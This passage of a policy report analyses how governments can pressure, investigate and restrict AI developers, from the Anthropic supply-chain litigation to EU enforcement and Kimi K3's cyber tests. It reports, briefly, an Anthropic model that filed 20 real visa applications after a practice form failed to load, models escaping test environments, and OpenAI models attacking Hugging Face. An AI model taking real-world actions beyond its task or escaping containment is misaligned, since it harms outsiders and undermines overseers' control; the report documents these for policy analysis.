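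Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contract, a less intrusive step than labelling it a threat. The majority thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising, according to the National Law Review. It accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. It also held that Anthropic's chance to respond after the decision satisfied the Constitution, because the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement.

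### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson relied on a common rule for interpreting lists, under which a general phrase at the end takes its meaning from the specific items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive acts carried out through deception. A restriction that the supplier has announced and written into the contract does not involve deception.

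Her reading also keeps the other words in the list from being redundant. If "manipulate" includes any arranging or controlling of a product, "sabotage" adds nothing, because everyone who sabotages a product also manipulates it. The act's history supports her too. Endrias and Rozenshtein say it concerned foreign-controlled companies such as Huawei and the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

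The majority also has textual arguments. The list includes "extract data", which does not specify a motive, and Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute refers to "an adversary". But a change in who can pose a risk doesn't necessarily change what counts as a risk, and Henderson's reading seems more natural. She also warned that under the majority's rule, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

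### Why did the two courts disagree?

The D.C. Circuit said that the two rulings were compatible because the statutes differ. That is true of the statutory question, since a supplier acting in good faith is certainly a "person" but is hard to describe as an "adversary".

The courts disagreed about the First Amendment. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the company's advocacy and its exclusion. Both courts relied on the Pentagon having kept negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority took this to mean that the Pentagon cared about the contract, not the criticism. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of the company and then quietly reach a deal.

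The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements and the secondary boycott, which look much more like punishment than the formal exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. The appeals judges were also more deferential. When they refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in wartime procurement, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Still, Michael's complaint about the press is hard to reconcile with a finding that speech played no part. The majority's decision would have been easier to defend if it had held that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic regardless of its speech.

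### What remains in force

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the secondary boycott, so Amazon can keep hosting Claude and a defence contractor can use it for purely private business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that nothing further had happened in Lin's case.

The section 4713 exclusion also remains in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems, and contractors may not use it "as part of the performance" of a covered contract. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a company that runs its payroll with software built on Claude, or one whose engineers use Claude on both private and military projects. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question, so the exclusion probably affects more business than it legally covers.

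On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

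Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### How much pressure does exclusion apply?

Anthropic's two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. By September, investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion. A developer of that size can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

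Anthropic feared losing much more through the effect on other customers. It told the California court that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly maximum under the Pentagon agreement. This was Anthropic's own estimate, made for a lawsuit, but some of the damage had already begun. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company about the designation, and one partner had replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

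The D.C. Circuit cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a reason to doubt that the designation had hurt its reputation. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures since March, so the valuation suggests that Anthropic could withstand a narrow exclusion. It is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have coped if Amazon and Google had been forbidden to deal with it.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions up to the ruling despite the exclusion, which was awkward for the government too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to press reports.

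Exclusion works better against a supplier that officials can easily replace. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified work, under a contract that also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published terms may amount to little more than "all lawful use". If so, the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from a competitor within a day. A small developer that earned most of its income from defence contracts would have found it much harder to hold out than Anthropic did.

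### Other developers' safeguards

Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, any such model could meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, and so could much ordinary software. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service whose seller can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would qualify if it refused to send staff unprotected into a war zone.

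The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on important technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. This risk may justify demanding guarantees of continued service, but it is a less convincing reason to stop contractors from using the product, because almost every supplier has some such power.

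Officials must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and they may not exclude a company to punish its speech. Neither limit gives a developer much certainty. The D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth on the findings, and a company that refuses a contract term will often explain why in public, which makes it hard to prove whether officials were reacting to the refusal or the explanation.

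A developer that wants military customers can reduce the risk by offering them a separate model with fewer trained refusals, although Anthropic had already done this. It could also say less about how it trains its models. The D.C. Circuit based much of its account of Claude's built-in restrictions on Anthropic's own descriptions of the principles and values it trains Claude to follow, so lawyers may now advise other developers to publish less.

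## What information can a government make a developer hand over?

If developers publish less about how they train their models, officials will depend more on their powers to demand information. Most of the powers described so far require officials to judge a particular model or company. Without good information, they are more likely to restrict the wrong model or to learn about the right one too late. In June 2026 they heard about the reported weakness in Fable's safeguards because Amazon telephoned them, though no law required it to. Information matters even more for training and for models that a company uses only internally, because export controls barely apply to either.

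### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building the largest models. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which is separate from the Title I power to make companies fill government orders first. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. Wilful refusal carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying a rated order.

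BIS sent a mandatory survey to selected companies on 26 January 2024. The Commerce Department would not say which companies had to answer, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). In September BIS proposed to replace the single survey with a permanent duty, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to notify BIS if it planned, within six months, either of two things:

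- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and fast connections between its machines

About 101,000 H100s would reach the second threshold when working on 16-bit numbers, but half as many would reach it when working on 8-bit numbers, because BIS did not adjust the threshold for bit length as it does with TPP.

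Notices were due every quarter. A company planning a large training run for September would have reported it by 15 April, and BIS would then have sent questions that the company had to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover the training, the results of safety tests, who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft. BIS did not ask for the weights. It promised to keep the answers confidential, as section 705 requires unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

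BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds, so each would have spent a few hundred hours a year on paperwork, and none would have needed permission to train anything. That makes it hard to accept industry groups' claim that government review would slow innovation.

The legal objection was stronger. Critics argued that Congress wrote the DPA to secure supplies for national defence, not to let officials supervise the safety of a commercial technology. BIS replied, in effect, that the two overlap, because arms makers were already putting AI into their products and the government needed to know which models were reliable and hard to sabotage. The act also expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and BIS has long used it to survey other industries.

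The text supports most of what BIS asked for. BIS's case was weakest on tests of whether a model could copy itself, which it justified partly by saying the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment. Mark and Scher's argument that agencies need new legislation to approve models has less force here, because a duty to report doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

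### California's law

No federal statute replaced the reporting duty, so the main binding rules now come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

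A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of the cases that alarmed Washington in 2026 would have fallen outside it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which nobody was hurt. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy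 failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications this way.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't override a state statute, so developers have to obey these laws unless a court or Congress blocks them.

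### An obligation without a statute

Anthropic reported the visa applications to the State Department on 8 October 2026. The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump set up that week to coordinate AI policy, announced that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in a statement quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

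The statement cited no statute and named no penalty. It mentioned only a memorandum of understanding with the developers, and the accord they had signed in September has no legal force. Eight days after the statement, the head of the group, Jay Clayton, was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Under the earlier distinction between orders, threats and requests, the statement was at most a threat. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

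The task force has until February 2027 to make its recommendations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a system through which companies would warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Michael also wrote the memorandum that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company in Anthropic's position might reasonably fear that the government would cite its incident reports in another such memorandum. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar fear by limiting when voluntary safety reports can be used to punish the people who file them, and Congress could do the same for AI.

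*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggests that Congress create a reporting regime, and attributes the incidents to badly built test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them. If that is right, officials should ask both what a company's models can do and how it isolates its test systems.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has statutory authority to demand information from developers. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos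 de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry extends to METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. METR's records would let investigators check the companies' accounts, but developers may be slower to invite outside researchers in if doing so can lead to a subpoena.

The legal basis is the commission's power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. This explains the request for marketing materials, because a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have may have deceived its customers. The request for visa applications fits less well, since those go to the State Department rather than to consumers. But an agency doesn't have to prove a violation before investigating. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts generally enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's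 authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant.

A company can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to limit or quash a demand, usually within 20 days, by arguing that it is too broad, too burdensome or outside the commission's powers. The commission itself rules on the request. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company can repeat its objections there. The company could also argue that the inquiry is retaliation for its speech, as the campaign group Media Matters did over an FTC demand in 2025. It can't refuse solely because the documents contain trade secrets, although the law restricts what the commission may do with them.

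These requests to quash normally become public, which makes them unattractive to a company about to sell shares. News of the demand for testimony came out on the day Anthropic filed to go public. In that filing, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. An investigation can therefore influence a developer before the commission has accused it of anything. As of early November, the commission had not accused either company.

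Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act also lets the commission order companies to answer questions for a study of a whole market. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that companies must comply even though they are not accused of wrongdoing, and that daily penalties can build up after a 30-day grace period. In January 2024 the FTC used these orders to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three cloud companies about their partnerships. In September 2025 it used them to ask seven companies about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The FTC could also use section 6(b) to study how developers test unreleased models, which might suit the subject better than an inquiry into two companies.

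States can also investigate developers. Several subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety in June 2026 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). In October, eight states sued the company over ChatGPT's safety for children.

### Users' conversations

Governments can also demand a provider's information about its users. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, American investigators generally need a warrant, based on probable cause of a crime, to read stored messages, but can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena. Congress wrote the act for email and rented computers, but it probably covers a chatbot's stored conversations too. In a federal warrant that became public in Maine in 2025, investigators asked OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's identity and conversations.

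The location of the data matters little. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and a federal appeals court later sided with it. But the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. The provider can object that disclosure would break foreign law. The act provides a procedure for this only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the foreign country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise the provider must rely on the courts' general willingness to respect foreign law.

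Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American providers, without individual warrants, to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes. A special court approves the general categories and procedures each year, but not the individual targets. Congress has to renew the section periodically, and in 2024 it widened the definition of a provider. If a model's provider falls within that definition, agencies could collect a foreign official's conversations with the model. They may not use section 702 to target Americans or anyone in the United States.

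### Could these orders reach model weights?

A warrant for a user's account would not produce the model's weights, because they aren't the user's data. But a developer that keeps its weights on Amazon's servers is Amazon's customer, and the weights are a file it has stored there. A judge could order Amazon to copy the file if investigators showed probable cause that it was evidence of a crime. Investigators could show that easily if thieves had hidden a stolen model there, but would find it very hard if officials merely wanted to test a lawful model for dangerous abilities. The copy might be useless, since a developer can encrypt its files and keep the key, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require a cloud company to decrypt what it can't read.

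Under section 702, agencies can't target Anthropic or OpenAI, because both are American companies. They might target a foreign developer that stores its weights with an American cloud provider, if the collection fell within an approved intelligence category. Outsiders can't know whether this has happened, because the categories and targets are secret.

Section 705 of the DPA allows inspection of "property", which could conceivably include model weights. But it is a power to gather information, and officials who used it to get a working copy of Claude would face the same objections as if they had seized one without statutory authority. Inspectors could learn most of what they need by running tests on the company's own servers.

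### What each power reveals

| Power | Planned training | Internal models | Incidents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 reports, as proposed in 2024 | Yes, six months ahead | Yes, above the threshold | If BIS asked | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Risk summaries | Only serious ones | No |
| Task force's demand | No | Only through incidents | Yes, with no stated penalty | No |
| FTC investigative demand | If relevant to a possible violation | If relevant | Yes | If relevant |
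| Warrant for stored data | Only as evidence of a crime | Only as evidence of a crime | Only as evidence of a crime | Yes, for specified accounts |
| Section 702 | No | Possibly, for foreign developers | No | Yes, for foreigners abroad |

A company can report only the incidents it has noticed. Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May, the company discovered the problem in late September, and the State Department heard in October. California's 15-day deadline would have made little difference, because it starts only at discovery. Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that developers have found virtually all such incidents after the fact. The companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors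 may find problems sooner, but the announced terms don't require them to tell the government.

Only the 2024 proposal would have given officials regular notice of large training runs before they began. The president could revive it without new legislation by ordering another section 705 survey. That would also give the task force's reporting demand a legal basis. Section 705 and other Defense Production Act powers expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them.

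## What can a state do when the developer or its model is abroad?

The US government can prosecute Anthropic's executives, subpoena its records and refuse to buy its products, partly because the company is based in San Francisco. Most governments deal with developers based abroad. Their power depends largely on what the developer has or wants in their territory, such as customers, offices or suppliers, and a developer that publishes its weights may need none of these.

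### A foreign company with local customers

The European Union uses access to its market as leverage. Its 2024 AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs to this group.

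A provider based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. This gives officials a contact within the EU, but the representative is often a specialist firm with no control over the model.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and, if the answers aren't good enough, evaluate the model. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights and the servers that host them. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what officials tested. None of the American powers to demand information clearly goes that far.

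Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed sum therefore sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

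In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The act gives it this power explicitly, whereas the US Commerce Department had to derive its power from export law in June 2026. The European power is narrower in some ways, because the Commission needs at least a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the act, the order applies only in the EU, and the provider can challenge it in the EU's courts.

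So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had not published training-data summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission sent separate questions about security, outside testing and monitoring to some of the most advanced developers.

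On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to go further, up to fines and removal from the market. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that would evaluate models had only 36 staff in July, which may make such measures difficult to carry out.

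The Commission's power also depends on how much a developer values European customers. In 2024 Meta did not license the image-processing versions of its Llama 3.2 models to companies or individuals based in the EU. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose a lot of revenue by leaving the European market, so they will probably comply with most demands. A Chinese developer with few paying customers in Europe would lose much less.

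### TikTok and Apple

A state can also act against the local companies that a foreign company depends on. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. The law could work without ByteDance's cooperation because it forbade American app stores and hosting companies to carry the app after the deadline, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a company that ignored the ban could in theory have faced penalties of about $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline for less than a day.

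President Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his administration negotiated a sale, which closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the statute's 20% limit, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. China had put that kind of algorithm on its list of restricted technology exports in 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's consent. The United States got most of what it wanted, but a year late and only after China, whose influence it was trying to remove, agreed to the deal.

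The same statute would probably not work against a Chinese chatbot because, apart from ByteDance's own products, it covers only services on which users can see one another's content. Congress could pass a similar law for chatbots, and app stores would be just as easy to regulate. But such a law would do little about a model that people can download and run themselves.

Britain tried to reach further, to a foreign company's users worldwide. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. The company may not reveal that it has received one. In January 2025 Apple reportedly received a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple can't read them. The order, which the *Washington Post* revealed in February, reportedly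 applied to users in every country, whereas the FBI's 2016 request to Apple in the San Bernardino case had concerned one phone.

Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain on 21 February instead of building a way around the encryption. It also appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. American officials objected to the order because it threatened Americans' data, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order, limited to British users. Apple said then that it still couldn't offer the feature to new users there.

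Britain therefore weakened the protection of its own residents' backups but did not get worldwide access. If it sent a similar notice to an AI developer, for example to obtain users' stored conversations, the developer could also withdraw the protected service from Britain alone. Removing a feature that customers can see also makes it hard to keep the order secret.

### A company that answers to another government

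Before they answer any foreign regulator, Chinese developers have to consider what Beijing might demand of them. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Chinese officials say this phrase limits the duty. Foreign governments generally assume that a company would comply anyway, because it could not realistically defeat the security services in court.

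China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires Chinese companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. If the EU's AI Office demanded access to weights on a server in Beijing, the developer might have to break Chinese law to obey European law. China also requires licences to export listed technologies. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI to the list, in the same update that covered TikTok's algorithm.

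China has used its powers even against a company that had moved abroad. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks using other companies' models, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that December, Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the deal complied with its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March, the authorities reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

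Beijing had no direct authority over Meta in California, but it had authority over the founders while they were in China. Its order to reverse the deal came about four months after the announcement. By then, a reversal could return shares and money but not erase what Meta's engineers had learned. The bigger effect may be on other Chinese founders, who now know that moving their company to Singapore may not be enough to let them sell it to an American buyer.

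The Netherlands had the opposite problem with Nexperia, a local company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He feared that its management was moving technology and production out of Europe. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder, and put almost all of Nexperia's shares under independent control.

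China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda had to cut production in North America. China began to allow exports again in November after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, but in February 2026 the court kept the chief executive suspended and ordered an investigation of the company. Meanwhile, the head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese plant, which was refusing its instructions.

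The Dutch government and court thus got control of Nexperia's headquarters but not of the factory. A government that took over a foreign AI developer's local office might fare worse, because the office would have staff and contracts but perhaps no copy of the weights. It would also have to expect retaliation, which could hit industries other than AI, just as China's most effective response to the Nexperia order hurt car factories.

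### Why a state can't recall published weights

The EAR's exclusion for published material applies once the public can get software or technology without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. After that, exporters generally need no licence to send it abroad, even to China.

BIS wrote this exclusion and has made exceptions to it. Since 2020, its regulations have covered certain files that would let a machine make a gun, even when the files are posted online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but it would come too late for weights already online. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that after releasing a model's weights, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone with a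 copy can remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

The problem became urgent in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot offered it through its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Graham and Xu, *Kimi's Tightrope*), so it fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran on K3 before its weights were released. One test, ExploitBench, measured how far models got towards working attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The other, The Last Ones, required the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task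 that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Well above K3 |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
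| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | Stalled before the end | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

K3 was clearly weaker than the best closed models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, since it is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success against a well-run company would be less likely.

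For someone planning an attack, the practical gap between K3 and the closed American models was smaller than the gap in their test scores. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have found those models less useful for an attack. K3's users, however, can remove its safeguards themselves.

AISI's separate July study of earlier models found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If this pattern continues, a government that restricts access to a closed model could give defenders some months to prepare. AISI warns that it may not continue, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026 that open-weight developers had yet to match.

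### What can governments do about Kimi K3?

The AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. K3 very probably does, given its size, and if so the Commission could ask Moonshot to withdraw it. Moonshot could delete its own upload and tell European companies to stop offering the model, but it could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

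American officials considered measures against the Chinese developers themselves. They accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which it denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table", as Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*. The Entity List restricts exports to a listed company but doesn't forbid Americans to download a file from a public website, so GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) overstates the effect of a listing when it says that one would effectively cut off American access to the models.

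Moonshot's licence terms would make sanctions more effective. Any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell K3 as a cloud service. Graham and Xu point out that this gives American regulators something to regulate. If the Treasury banned dealings with Moonshot, Amazon couldn't lawfully make such an agreement. A company that ran K3 on its own servers for its own staff wouldn't need an agreement, and criminals would ignore the requirement.

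Regulating the cloud is still useful, because few people own enough hardware to run K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. But a Chinese company could rent that many H100s abroad to run the model without triggering the BIS rule of November 2026 on rented chips. Sixty-four H100s have a combined TPP of about 1 million, a twelfth of the rule's threshold.

More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the administration not to restrict open-weight models. Many of them profit when others use such models, but they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. There is some evidence for this, as Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Gomes adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that bans push users towards unsupervised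 informal channels. That is plausible, but most of his evidence concerns smuggled chips and unauthorised use of chatbots at work, which are only loosely comparable. His argument also doesn't answer the strongest argument for restriction, which is that a government can allow a release later but can't reverse one.

### States without a frontier developer

The June 2026 directive alarmed allied governments because it cut off their companies and agencies along with everyone else. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*. CEPA likewise concluded that governments which base their operations on American models are at the mercy of a foreign power. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, so few countries can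 easily find another supplier.

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that these states should treat independence as a matter of degree. They propose several measures that would be cheaper than training a frontier model, and give order-of-magnitude estimates of the costs.

| Option | Estimated cost | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National servers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model | Needs imported chips and other countries' models |
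| Legal control over data, with powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data | Doesn't keep a foreign model available |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers | Starts from someone else's model |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI systems | Testers need access to the models |
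| Training frontier models | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, plus $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Dependence on foreign developers | Out of reach for almost every state |

The estimate for national servers looks reasonable. At $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips, each chip and its share of the cluster costs $30,000–50,000, so the 64 chips needed to run one copy of K3 would cost about $2–3 million. A government could buy 20 such systems for $40–60 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. It would then have a capable model that no foreign government could switch off, although the model would fall further behind the frontier each month.

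Britain has chosen roughly this approach. It is spending £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and British companies are building a national open-weight model. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster needs about 25 to 35 times as much. Britain also has the AI Security Institute, one of the best testing bodies in the world, but the institute's expertise is less useful when American officials ask developers for the first chance to test new models.

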